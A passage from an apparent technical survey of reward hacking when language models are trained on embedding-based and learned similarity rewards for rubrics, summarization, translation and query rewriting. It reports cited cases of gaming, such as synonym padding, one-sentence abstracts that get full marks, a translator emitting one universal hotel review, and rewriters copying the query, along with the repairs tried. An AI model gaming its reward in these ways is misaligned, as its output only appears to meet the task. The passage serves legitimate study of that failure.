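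The matcher keeps only one copy of each family, so a policy that writes "happy, joyful, cheerful, delighted" can have the same precision as one that writes "happy". Each extra synonym is also another chance to match a label, perhaps because the five wheels group words differently. The policy learned to write long lists. To prevent both this and the repeated critiques, a score has to count each required point as a match only once, but include everything the policy wrote in the length.

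Lian and colleagues kept the matcher and multiplied the reward by a length penalty. For an output of $o$ words and $y$ human labels, with $o>y$, they tried

$$\frac{1}{o-y+1},\qquad \frac{y}{o},\qquad \frac{\log y}{\log o}.$$

For eight words and two labels, the three formulas give 0.14, 0.25 and 0.33. The paper describes the logarithmic penalty as the mildest. But with only one label, $\log y$ is 0, so a second word would remove the whole reward.

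All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. The test score fell slightly, from 68.39 without a penalty to 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05 with the three penalties in the order above. The test used the same wheel-based $F_1$, which ignores synonyms, so it can't show whether people would prefer the shorter lists. The harshest penalty, $1/(o-y+1)$, also made the reward deteriorate during training.

### A full score for one sentence

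A policy can also satisfy a list by writing too little. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write artificial abstracts of biology papers, which analysts could use in place of private documents. Each prompt specifies eight fields, such as the research area, the organism and the sample size. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then extracts the same fields from the abstract, and the reward is the share that match the prompt.

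Agreement rose during training, but the policy began to write very short summaries, while real abstracts in the dataset average about 300 tokens. One summary, a single sentence about synaptic plasticity and spatial memory in fruit flies, scored 8 out of 8. The words "We experimentally evaluated" satisfied the field for laboratory work, and mentioning flies satisfied the field for animal replicates. A single sentence could also easily meet the disease field's requirement that no specific disease be mentioned.

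MAUVE, a score that uses embeddings to compare a set of generated texts with real ones, fell sharply despite a KL penalty with an initial coefficient of 0.2, five times the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

A precision term would not have helped, because everything in the sentence is relevant to the list. A penalty on long outputs would have made the problem worse. The reward scored each field separately and never tested whether the result was an abstract. Other rubric rewards score criteria separately on purpose. *DR Tulu* (2025), for example, instructs its judge to score one criterion and ignore the answer's other qualities.

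An embedding matcher might not have given this sentence full marks, because the sentence only implies "Cellular". But it would probably have accepted a worse output that just copied the eight field values from the prompt, since each value would match itself perfectly.

Hu and colleagues solved the problem by adding ordinary supervised training on complete abstracts. For each set of fields, they sampled several abstracts from the model before reinforcement learning and kept the one that matched the most fields. The loss became

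$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\gamma L_{\text{SFT}},$$

where $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is next-word training on the chosen abstracts and $\gamma$ fell from 2 to 0.5 during the run. The new policy matched about as many fields as the one trained without this term, and MAUVE stayed high. The added term holds the policy to the starting model's style, so it will also tend to preserve that model's faults.

### Limits of the repairs

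Precision discourages irrelevant text, and also repetition if each point counts only once. But it also penalizes useful content that the list omits, such as a warning about when an ankle needs an X-ray. Counting sentences creates another loophole, because a policy can pack several claims into one long sentence. Ryu and colleagues partly prevent this by failing any sentence that contains a factual error. Embeddings are poorly suited to that check, since a false claim's embedding can be very close to a true one's.

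Length penalties take little compute and don't depend on the matcher. But they need a suitable target length, and they don't distinguish useful sentences from useless ones or correct text from incorrect text.

Checks on the whole text can catch errors that no list item mentions. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), an answer earns a grounding reward only if it has no unsupported or contradictory sentences. This reward alone gives the model no reason to cover more of the question, so one version adds it to a reward for rubric coverage, but then enough coverage can make up for an unsupported claim. *V-Rubrics* (2026) is stricter, because a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the answer and the points covered, but this works only for mistakes that the list names.

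*MetaRubric* (2026) has a language model score each item and then the whole response for support, relevance, coherence and concision. Unsupported claims count against the response even if they are unrelated to anything on the list. This covers most of the failures above, but the policy can now also exploit the judge's errors in scoring those broader qualities.

### Checking the policy outside the rubric

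A policy's score on the rubric used to train it should rise during training whether or not its outputs improve. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) therefore also used measures that don't involve the rubric in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a small model to rewrite questions for a search system. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, which gave four weighted criteria: keeping the meaning, keeping names and other key details, being specific and being well formed. A language model scores each rewrite on these criteria, and the reward combines that score with one for the search results.

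To detect gaming of the rubric, the paper's protocol includes a retrieval measure that doesn't depend on the language-model judge. On about 9,000 test questions, the answer appeared in the top three results 73.6 to 74.0% of the time with the rubric, depending on its weight. It appeared 71.9% of the time both with the retrieval reward alone and with the original, unrewritten questions. The paper's headline gain of up to 6% is relative to a pass-or-fail reward, which reached 68.0%, lower than the original questions.

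This measure is held out from the rubric but not from the whole reward, which gives credit for placing the answer in the top three results. It shows that adding the rubric helped retrieval, but it might not detect gaming of the retrieval score. Bansal and colleagues also asked two language models not used in training to rate the final answers without seeing the rubric. With three search results, the average rating rose from 0.743 to about 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is small, but both models gave higher ratings at every rubric weight. Bansal and colleagues expect the method to work in law and medicine too, but these results come from one dataset of general-knowledge questions.

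## Summarization and translation: what policies learned to write

Researchers have trained summarization and translation models on similarity scores since at least 2019, with very different results. A policy trained on BERTScore wrote news summaries that readers preferred to summaries from a policy trained partly on ROUGE. But a translation policy trained on BLEURT translated more than a third of its English test sentences into nearly the same German hotel review.

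### News summaries trained on BERTScore

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2019) used BERTScore's $F_1$ as the reward on two news datasets. Gigaword has one-sentence summaries of short texts, and CNN/Daily Mail has longer summaries of whole articles. The policy first learned to predict the next word of human summaries. Reinforcement learning then made a sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than the policy's most probable summary. In the table, repetition means repeated words for Gigaword and repeated five-word runs for CNN/Daily Mail.

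| Training | Gigaword: BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Repetition | CNN/Daily Mail: BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word only | 65.78 | 40.77 | – | 62.77 | 29.46 | – |
| ROUGE-L and next-word | 66.50 | 42.72 | 11.57% | 61.38 | 33.07 | 66.82% |
| BERTScore and next-word | 67.02 | 42.29 | 20.15% | 66.64 | 31.28 | 25.98% |
| BERTScore only | 67.06 | 41.73 | 7.20% | 66.93 | 30.96 | 22.03% |

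Crowd workers compared 500 pairs of summaries from the BERTScore-only policy and the policy trained on ROUGE-L and next-word prediction. On CNN/Daily Mail, they found the BERTScore policy's summary more fluent 54.0% of the time and less fluent 31.7% of the time. For relevance to the article, the figures were 48.7% and 38.5%. They also favored the BERTScore policy on both fluency and relevance for Gigaword.

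Greedy matching can reward repetition, so the drop in repetition is surprising. It is partly explained by the comparison policy, which repeats two-thirds of its five-word runs and is therefore easy to improve on. The paper gives no repetition figures for the model before reinforcement learning, so BERTScore training may have raised or lowered its repetition. The Gigaword figures are also erratic. Adding next-word training to the BERTScore reward nearly tripled repetition, and the paper doesn't explain why.

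The choice of embeddings may also affect whether repetition raises the score. Li, Lei and colleagues used BERT's contextual embeddings, whereas Jin and Gildea used T5's lowest-level ones. In one example, a summary ending "vote yes to euro" scored 96.63, and the same summary ending "euro euro" scored 95.05. But an extra token can hardly beat the output's average match when that average is already near 97. A weak summary has a lower average, so repetition could still raise its score.

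The workers didn't check the summaries for factual accuracy, which matters most in medicine. Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, tried BERTScore on summaries of chest X-ray reports and found that it generalized poorly. They give no figures, but note that such scores come from models trained mostly on web and news text. Li, Lei and colleagues were summarizing news, which resembles the text their encoder was trained on.

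For the X-ray reports, a program read each summary and recorded which conditions were present or absent. The reward was the share of these records that matched the human summary, combined with ROUGE-L in some runs. On reports from Stanford's hospital, a score for factual agreement rose from 55.9 with next-word training to 65.9 with the factual reward. Using ROUGE-L alone as the reward raised it to 63.2. But ROUGE-L can badly misjudge single cases. In the paper's example, it gives 0.77 to a summary that wrongly reports no collapsed lung and 0.44 to a correct one.

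### Translations that grew longer

Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, trained translation models on the cosine similarity between the output and the reference. They used minimum risk training, an older method than GRPO. For each source sentence $x$, the policy proposes a list of candidate translations. The loss is their average cost, weighted by how probable the policy finds each one:

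$$L_{\text{risk}}=\sum_{u} q(u)\,c(u),\qquad q(u)=\frac{p(u\mid x)}{\sum_{u'}p(u'\mid x)},$$

where $c(u)$ is 1 minus the reward. The slope of this loss with respect to $\log p(u\mid x)$ is $q(u)\,[c(u)-L_{\text{risk}}]$, so training raises the probability of candidates that cost less than the weighted average. Suppose two candidates have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 0.7 and 0.9. The average reward is 0.74, and the second candidate gets an upward push of 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032, while the first gets an equal push downward. GRPO also compares candidates with an average, but it divides by the standard deviation and doesn't weight by probability. The candidates here were the eight best translations from beam search, which looks for highly probable outputs instead of sampling them.

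With cosine similarity alone, the policy wrote long sentences, often by repeating words. The encoder averages fixed word-piece vectors, so repeating a whole sentence cost nothing. Wieting and colleagues first penalized only outputs longer than the reference, but this favored short ones. Their final reward penalizes a difference in either direction:

$$R=\exp\!\Big[\tfrac14\Big(1-\frac{\max(|r|,|h|)}{\min(|r|,|h|)}\Big)\Big]\cos(u,v),$$

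where $|r|$ and $|h|$ are the lengths of the reference and the output. An output 10% too long keeps 97.5% of its score, and one twice as long keeps 78%. The training loss also included next-word prediction on the references, with a weight between 0.2 and 0.4.

For each source language, translators then rated 200 translations into English from 0 to 5. The arrows in the table run from the model trained only on next-word prediction to the model trained on similarity.

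| Source language | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 67.55 → 68.89 | 17.02 → 17.60 | 0.98 → 1.02 |
| German | 76.19 → 77.52 | 27.52 → 28.56 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Russian | 69.13 → 70.69 | 17.92 → 18.44 | 1.22 → 1.31 |
| Turkish | 65.97 → 67.76 | 14.47 → 15.47 | 0.98 → 0.78 |

The Turkish result fits the definition of gaming because similarity rose while quality fell. The main symptom was repetition. BLEU, which was not in the reward, also rose by a full point, so it did not reveal the drop in quality. A developer who used BLEU as the only held-out measure would have ranked this run second of the four, barely behind the German one.

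Wieting and colleagues suspect that the reward works only if the policy already translates reasonably well, since the Turkish model started with the lowest BLEU. The human ratings don't support this, because the Turkish model started with the same rating as the Czech one and a slightly higher rating than the German one. Different translators may have rated each language, though, which would make the ratings hard to compare.

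A length penalty can't stop repetition within a sentence of the right length. For the reference "We are talking about the 21st century: servants", the similarity-trained policy wrote "In the 21st century, the 21st century is servants", which is one word longer and so receives only a small penalty. The model without reinforcement learning produced the same sentence, so training with the similarity reward left an existing fault uncorrected.

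The similarity reward did better than a BLEU reward on content words. Averaged over the four languages, the $F_1$ for reproducing the reference's numbers was 1.5 points higher for the policy trained on similarity than for one trained on BLEU. In contrast, Amrhein and Sennrich found that translations chosen with COMET had more wrong numbers than those chosen with BLEU. The similarity reward may have done better on numbers because an encoder that averages fixed vectors can give rare, informative tokens longer vectors.

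The cosine similarity reward also gave a finer signal than BLEU. It gave two candidates for the same sentence different scores 99.0% of the time, compared with 85.1% for BLEU. This may be why training on similarity raised BLEU scores more than training on BLEU itself did.

### Overfitting, and choosing among metrics

A policy can also get worse by overfitting its training data. *BERTTune* (Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi, 2021) trained translation models directly on BERTScore without reinforcement learning. Choosing a word is a discrete step that blocks the gradient, so the method replaced each chosen word with an average of all word embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. It then passed these averages to a fixed language model that computed BERTScore.

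The best version raised BERTScore by 0.76 points and BLEU by 0.36 on German–English test data. On the validation data, BERTScore peaked in the second pass through the training set and returned to its starting level by the fourth, while BLEU declined. A gamed reward would have stayed high on new sentences, so the falling BERTScore suggests overfitting. The model also has little opportunity to pad its output, because during training it predicts one word for each position in the reference.

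In *Comparing BERT-based Reward Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*, Nakatani, Kajiwara and Ninomiya (2022) trained a separate German–English model on each of eight rewards. They used all eight rewards to evaluate and rank these models, along with one trained without reinforcement learning.

| Reward | What it measures | Correlation with human ratings | Average rank of the trained model |
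|---|---|---|---|
| STS BERT | Sentence similarity, learned from human ratings | 0.606 | 1.50 |
| BLEURT | Translation quality, learned from human ratings | 0.856 | 2.38 |
| BERTScore | Token matching | 0.759 | 4.00 |
| chrF | Shared runs of characters and words | 0.577 | 4.63 |
| SimCSE | Whole-text similarity | 0.678 | 5.13 |
| BERT Regressor | Translation quality, learned from human ratings | 0.776 | 5.75 |
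| Sentence-BERT | Whole-text similarity | 0.659 | 6.00 |
| BLEU | Shared runs of words | 0.471 | 7.50 |
| None | – | – | 7.75 |

STS BERT was the best reward for training, but it ranked only sixth at predicting human ratings of finished translations. Across the eight rewards, the rankings for training and for predicting human ratings had a correlation of 0.33, so a metric's accuracy was a poor guide to its value in training. But the differences between the trained models are small. STS BERT raised BLEU from 33.73 to 34.09, and no human judged the new translations, so they may not be the best ones. The two whole-text encoders were among the weaker rewards, and Sentence-BERT raised BLEU by only 0.05.

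None of these runs collapsed. All kept next-word training in the loss, with a weight of 0.3, and stopped when the reward metric no longer improved on validation data.

### The hotel review

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, removed the next-word term and trained the policy on each metric alone. They tested BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET, BARTScore and UniTE on translation to and from English for German, Chinese and Finnish. BARTScore uses the probability that a language model, BART, assigns to one text given another. UniTE is a trained metric that can compare the output with the reference alone or with both the reference and the source.

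For each translation direction, the researchers trained a model on next-word prediction and then applied minimum risk training with twelve candidates per sentence. They kept the version that scored highest on the metric being optimized. The table shows how the scores changed for the English–German version they kept.

| Metric used as reward | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
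|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
| UniTE, source and reference | +21.7% | −39.1% | −4.3% |

COMET scores can be negative, so they can fall by more than 100%. BLEU reached zero, meaning the BLEURT-trained policy's output shared essentially nothing with the references.

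On 3,003 test sentences, this policy wrote one text 689 times and a second, which differs only in a capital letter, 386 times. Both clumsily praise a hotel's location and courteous staff in German, using the nonexistent word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "helphelpful". This text is a fully universal output, since its BLEURT score barely depends on the reference. It scores 0.897 when the reference is the single letter "a", 0.869 when it is "123" and 0.834 when it is "May the sunshine always be with you."

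BARTScore led to a different universal output. The policy's two most frequent German–English translations were both "Mallorca!" repeated over and over, differing only in length. It produced them 141 and 137 times.

BERTScore was stable in all six directions but never rose by more than 0.9%, so it was a safe reward with little benefit. COMET and UniTE did not collapse either, and Yan and colleagues suggest that they may be more robust. However, when UniTE used both the source and the reference, its score rose by 21.7% while BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET all fell. Without human ratings, it is impossible to tell whether the policy learned good paraphrases or began to exploit UniTE.

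### Frequent sentences or a weak metric?

Yan and colleagues attribute the BLEURT result to the training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the policy could easily produce one for any input. They suggest that BLEURT overrates such text because its own training data came from similar sources. They attribute the BARTScore result to the metric's design, because a score based on probability favors predictable text, and a repeated word is very easy to predict.

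Their results for the other directions allow a test.

| Direction | BLEURT reward: BLEURT | BLEU | BARTScore reward: BARTScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | −100% | +92.2% | −100% |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | +88.9% | −100% |
| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | +83.1% | −100% |
| German–English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +39.0% | −99.7% |
| Chinese–English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +37.3% | −98.0% |
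| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.2% | −7.9% |

The German–English model learned from the same hotel reviews with source and target reversed, but training it on BLEURT caused no collapse. Frequent sentences in the corpus are therefore not enough to cause collapse. BLEURT failed badly for German and Chinese output, partly for Finnish and never for English, which suggests a weakness in how it scores other languages. In that case, the universal text the policy finds would depend on the corpus, while its score would depend on the metric.

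The three runs into English reached their best BLEURT score within 550 steps, whereas the English–German run took 5,750. A universal English text may still exist that the policies translating into English did not find.

The explanation based on BARTScore's design is better supported. Training on BARTScore destroyed the translations in five of six directions, across different languages and corpora and two versions of the score. The exception was Finnish–English, which the paper doesn't explain. Another version, which measures how well the output predicts the reference, led to universal suffixes that the policy could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

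### Two repairs, tested on English–German

The first repair returns next-word training to the loss:

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{risk}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{NLL}},$$

where $L_{\text{NLL}}$ is the next-word loss on the reference. It penalizes the policy for giving low probability to the correct translation, and a policy that writes hotel reviews gives it almost none. With BLEURT as the reward and $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, the collapse disappeared. The trained metrics rose, while BLEU and BERTScore held steady. Stopping the original run before it collapsed gave larger gains on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

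The second repair rewards a combination of metrics. The hotel review scores well on BLEURT but very poorly on BERTScore, so combining the two removes most of the incentive to write it. Combining BLEURT with COMET also worked, and raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. COMET was part of that reward, so its rise is weak evidence that the translations improved.

To check for universal outputs, Yan and colleagues computed the entropy of the policy's output frequencies,

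$$H=-\sum_i f_i\log_2 f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of test sentences that received translation $i$. Entropy was 6.58 for the policy trained on BLEURT alone and 11.55 for both combinations, the same as for the human translations. But 11.55 is also the maximum for 3,003 sentences, since $\log_2 3003=11.55$, and any policy reaches it by never writing exactly the same text twice. The measure would miss a universal suffix after a different translation each time. It is a good alarm for total collapse and says little about quality.

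### Metrics that share an encoder

A second metric helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained model tended to move together during training. BLEURT correlated most strongly with BERTScore, and both use BERT or its close relative RoBERTa. COMET correlated most strongly with UniTE, and both use XLM-RoBERTa. If the shared model is the cause, a developer should choose a held-out metric built on a different one.

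The correlations Nakatani and colleagues calculated across finished translations suggest another cause. STS BERT and BERT Regressor, which start from the same small BERT, correlate at 0.648. SimCSE and their version of Sentence-BERT, which start from different pretrained models but both learn sentence similarity, correlate at 0.856. BLEURT and BERT Regressor, which both learned from ratings of translations, correlate at 0.866. What a metric learned to predict seems to matter at least as much as the model it started from. COMET and UniTE are also alike in what they learned to predict, so the first study's results can't separate the two causes.

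BERTScore and BLEURT share an underlying model, but the hotel review still lowered BERTScore by 107% while raising BLEURT. A related metric can expose a failure this extreme, though it may miss a subtler one, such as the wrong numbers that COMET penalizes too little.

### Do large language models do the same?

All these policies were small models that predate large language models. The one that wrote hotel reviews had six encoder and six decoder layers and learned from only 4.3 million sentence pairs. Studies from 2025 and 2026 trained language models with billions of parameters on similar metrics, usually with GRPO. These studies also report gaming, but in other forms.

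In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with BLEU, COMETKiwi or their sum as the reward. COMETKiwi is a trained metric that compares the output with the source and needs no reference. The table gives results for the seven-billion-parameter model on English–Chinese. XCOMET, another trained metric, was not part of any reward.

| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
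| None | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| BLEU and COMETKiwi | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training on COMETKiwi lowered BLEU by a quarter but raised XCOMET by almost ten points. The policy did not collapse, even without a KL penalty, but the run made only one pass through about 13,000 examples. Feng and colleagues interpret the lower BLEU as a shift toward freer translation. The rise in XCOMET supports this interpretation, but the two COMET metrics have similar designs and training data, so they may overrate the same things.

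Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, saw a similar fall in BLEU and called it reward hacking. Their policy, trained with only COMET or COMETKiwi as the reward, wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. Copying the source is the translation equivalent of copying the prompt, and it is an obvious way to exploit a metric that compares the output with the source. A free paraphrase may be a good translation, but an untranslated word usually isn't, so both studies could be right about their own policies. Someone would have to read the outputs to check, because BLEU can fall in either case.

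Both groups added BLEU to the reward. For Feng and colleagues, this lowered XCOMET by three points compared with COMETKiwi alone but kept the wording much closer to the references. Ye and colleagues report that BLEU and COMET then rose together. Their models also write out their reasoning before translating, and the quality reward doesn't cover the reasoning. When Ye and colleagues started reinforcement learning without first training the model on examples of reasoning, three stock sentences soon made up about 73% of its reasoning for Chinese–English.

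In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) asked three-billion-parameter models for easily readable Japanese translations and rewarded the sum of BLEURT and a readability score. A Llama model eventually stopped translating and answered in simple English. One such answer scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. The untrained model's translations averaged 0.65 on BLEURT, so writing in the wrong language lowered the BLEURT score by only about 0.08, far less than it raised the readability score.

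Their explanation is that readability scores varied more than BLEURT scores. When two rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the GRPO advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of their sum. If readability's standard deviation is three times BLEURT's, the correlations are 0.95 for readability and 0.32 for BLEURT. Normalizing each reward separately within the group makes both correlations 0.71. With this change, the Llama model's average BLEURT was 0.66 instead of 0.60, and GPT-4o mini preferred its translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, up from 35.6%.

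Under ordinary GRPO, BLEURT scores for the other two models in that study stayed closer to their starting level, and GPT-4o mini preferred the models' outputs after training to those from before. The amount of gaming therefore depends on the policy being trained as well as on the score used as the reward.

Preference models have failed on translation too. In *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a policy trained to translate video subtitles raised its reward by adding content that was not in the source. Researchers have started to add checks that a metric lacks. *Mending the Holes* (2026), for example, tests the output's language and word alignment alongside its estimated quality.

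As policies improve, the metric may start to limit them. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected Chinese and English texts full of idioms and slang, and paired an expert's translation of each with a machine translation that BLEURT had picked from four. CometKiwi-XXL, a large version of COMETKiwi, ranked the expert's translation higher in 46.7% of pairs, barely more than the 44.7% from random scoring. On such texts, a policy trained on this metric would get almost no signal to translate as the expert did.

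## Retrieval: rewriting queries to please the retriever

Search often fails because a query and the text that answers it use different words. Developers can train a language model to rewrite the query, rewarding it based on how well the search works. The encoder runs the search as well as scoring the rewrite, unlike in translation, where it only scores the output, so a rewrite that scores higher can be a real improvement. But some trained rewriters have learned to return the user's query unchanged, and one learned to list several things the user might have meant.

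### How a search becomes a reward

A dense retriever embeds every document in a collection in advance. It then embeds each incoming query and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A query rewriter is a policy that turns the user's query $q$ into a new query $q'$ before the search. A rewriter can also work with older methods such as BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query.

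Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TongSearch-QR*, reward the similarity itself. If $d_1,\dots,d_m$ are the documents known to be relevant, the reward is the average gain in cosine similarity over the original query:

$$R=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[\cos(q',d_i)-\cos(q,d_i)\big].$$

The subtracted term is the same for every rewrite of a query, so it cancels in GRPO, which they use for training.

Most other rewriters learn from the ranked list of results. A common measure is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG@$k$. A relevant document at rank $r$ scores $1/\log_2(r+1)$ if it is in the top $k$ and 0 otherwise, and NDCG@$k$ is the sum of these scores divided by the highest possible sum. With one relevant document, NDCG@10 is 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.29 at rank 10 and 0 from rank 11 on. Recall@$k$ is the share of the relevant documents that appear in the top $k$.

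The similarity reward does not depend on how competing documents score. Suppose the relevant document has a cosine of 0.70 with the original query and its closest competitor has 0.68. A vaguer rewrite might raise these to 0.75 and 0.78. The reward is +0.05, even though the relevant document drops to second place and NDCG falls from 1 to 0.63.

A ranking reward would catch this, but it often gives no signal. Bansal and colleagues sampled eight rewrites per question from an untrained model. The eight scores differed for only 6.5% of questions with a hit-or-miss reward, compared with 41.4% with a graded retrieval reward. Ranking rewards also require a document collection and labels for the relevant documents. Qin and colleagues chose similarity partly to avoid these requirements, and built their training data from questions and answers on Stack Exchange.

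Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of reward directly, though their policy rewrites documents instead of queries. In one example, the policy added comments to a piece of code, which raised the code's similarity to a relevant query from 0.529 to 0.597 and moved it from second place to first. The table gives average results on three code-search datasets.

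| Reward | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|
| None (untrained rewriter) | 75.1 |
| Similarity, relevant queries only | 76.1 |
| Similarity, relevant and irrelevant queries | 76.4 |
| Ranking, relevant queries only | 76.0 |
| Ranking, relevant and irrelevant queries | 77.3 |

The ranking reward did better only when it also covered irrelevant queries, for which the document should not come up. Without them, a document rewriter has an incentive to make the document rank highly for every query, much like someone writing an adversarial passage. The differences are small, and on one dataset adding irrelevant queries to the similarity reward lowered NDCG from 94.5 to 93.1.

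### When a higher score is not a gain

If the relevance labels are right and the retriever stays the same, a higher ranking score on new queries reflects a real improvement in the search results users will get. The gain may disappear when the retriever changes. Uzan and colleagues trained one policy for a small Qwen encoder and another for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, then tested each policy with both encoders on a collection of visual documents.

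| Rewriter | NDCG@5 with the Qwen encoder | NDCG@5 with the OpenAI encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.53 | 53.33 |
| Trained for the Qwen encoder | 57.35 | 52.19 |
| Trained for the OpenAI encoder | 51.52 | 57.65 |

Each policy raised its own encoder's score by more than four points and lowered the other's by about one. Each still gained about 1.5 points with a larger encoder from the same family. A developer who replaces the encoder may therefore have to retrain the rewriter. *Annotation-Free Reinforcement Learning Query Rewriting via Verifiable Search Reward* (2025), which uses NDCG as its reward, recommends a separate rewriter for every retriever.

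Even changing the number of results counted can turn a gain into a loss. Bansal and colleagues trained a policy on a retrieval reward based on the top ten results. Its queries found the answer in the top three for 68.98% of questions, against 71.91% for the original questions. They also did slightly worse in the top ten, at 81.96% against 83.32%. When the researchers added the experts' rubric to the reward, policies trained on the top ten found about 73.6% of answers in the top three.

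Testing with another retriever can also reveal gaming. A policy can game a reward that scores only its final output, as the translation policy that wrote hotel reviews did. So Qin and colleagues aren't justified in calling their similarity reward "inherently immune to reward hacking" on the grounds that it scores only the final rewrite and not the reasoning that led to it.

But their results suggest that gaming was not a serious problem. They trained the rewriter with an encoder's cosine similarity as the reward, then tested it with BM25, which uses no embeddings, on a benchmark where matching questions to the right documents takes reasoning. The seven-billion-parameter rewriter raised NDCG@10 from 14.5 to 27.9, compared with 26.5 for rewrites by GPT-4o. Rewrites that only exploited a quirk of the encoder would hardly have helped BM25.

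Not all of that gain comes from the reward, since another model of the same size reached 21.8 without this training. Results also varied by subject, with NDCG rising from 18.9 to 57.9 on biology questions but falling from 24.4 to 23.6 on programming puzzles.

### Rewarding the results of the search

In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter query rewriter on search results alone. The reward is a retrieval measure plus a bonus for the right output format. The measure is recall for medical literature, the rank of the first passage that contains the answer for factual questions, and NDCG for standard search benchmarks. They trained the rewriter with PPO and a KL penalty.

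The largest gain was on PubMed, a search engine for medical papers, where the rewriter raised the share of relevant papers that appeared in the first 3,000 results from 10.36% to 65.07%. PubMed searches combine terms with operators such as AND and OR, so the rewriter could improve by learning this query language. The gains were much smaller with dense retrievers.

| Dataset | BM25, original → rewritten | Dense retriever, original → rewritten |
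|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 44.2 → 66.4 | 82.5 → 84.1 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 61.1 → 63.1 | 70.0 → 70.1 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 14.7 → 34.0 | 37.0 → 37.7 |
| MS MARCO, science questions | 38.8 → 41.1 | 31.1 → 36.1 |

Across all eight datasets, NDCG@10 rose by an average of 8.3 points with BM25 and 1.5 with dense retrievers. Jiang and colleagues note that the encoder they used for FEVER and HotpotQA had been trained on data for those benchmarks. It already handled the original questions well, so rewriting them helped little. For the science questions they used an encoder without such training, and the gain was larger. This doesn't explain why NFCorpus gained only 0.7, since they don't list it among the encoder's training datasets.

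Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation*, also found that training helped BM25 more consistently than dense retrievers, and sometimes made dense retrieval worse. They compared trained rewriters with a method that needs no training, in which a language model writes a passage that might answer the question and the retriever searches with that passage. This method often matched or beat trained rewriters, especially with a strong model. They got their best results by training the policy to write such passages. A made-up passage may be easier for encoders trained on passages to match than a reworded question.

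On factual questions, the policy trained by Jiang and colleagues sometimes included its own guess at the answer in the query. It did this in 41.5% of queries on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, but only 4.6% on SQuAD, whose questions are about given passages. When another model removed the guesses, performance on TriviaQA dropped sharply. A correct guess helps the search find supporting text, but a wrong one may bring up passages about the wrong answer, which a user could easily take as confirmation. Training discourages wrong guesses on the training questions, but doesn't prevent them on subjects the model knows less about.

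A reward based on recall also does not penalize long queries. When the policy had to write PubMed queries without reasoning first, the queries kept getting longer. Recall reached only 51.90%, and a round of testing took about 10.5 hours instead of one hour.

### Copying the user's query

Xu and colleagues write that rewards a program can check, such as retrieval measures, avoid reward hacking. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2025) report a counterexample in *SAGE*. When they reproduced earlier rewriters, including Jiang and colleagues' rewriter, the policies tended to return the user's query word for word.

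Copying the original query is a safe choice when the retriever is already good. On HotpotQA, the original queries had an NDCG@10 of 0.6633, and rewrites by the untrained model, Qwen3-4B, had 0.6366. The encoder had probably been trained on similar queries, so even a sensible change of wording could lower the score. One of the earlier methods also included an instruction to keep the query if the model couldn't find a better one.

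GRPO then makes copying hard to unlearn. Copies of a query retrieve the same documents and get the same reward, so a group of sixteen copies gives the policy no learning signal. If fifteen outputs are copies and the sixteenth is a slightly worse rewrite, the rewrite gets an advantage of −3.87. The policy would have to sample a better rewrite by chance before it could learn that rewriting can get a higher reward than copying.

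Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it is a borderline case. They want to improve NDCG itself, and a copied query does retrieve as well as its score indicates. The search is no worse than it would be without a rewriter, so the harm is wasted training and missed improvements.

They made two changes. A new prompt encouraged the model to try alternatives, and a penalty $p$ applied to exact copies:

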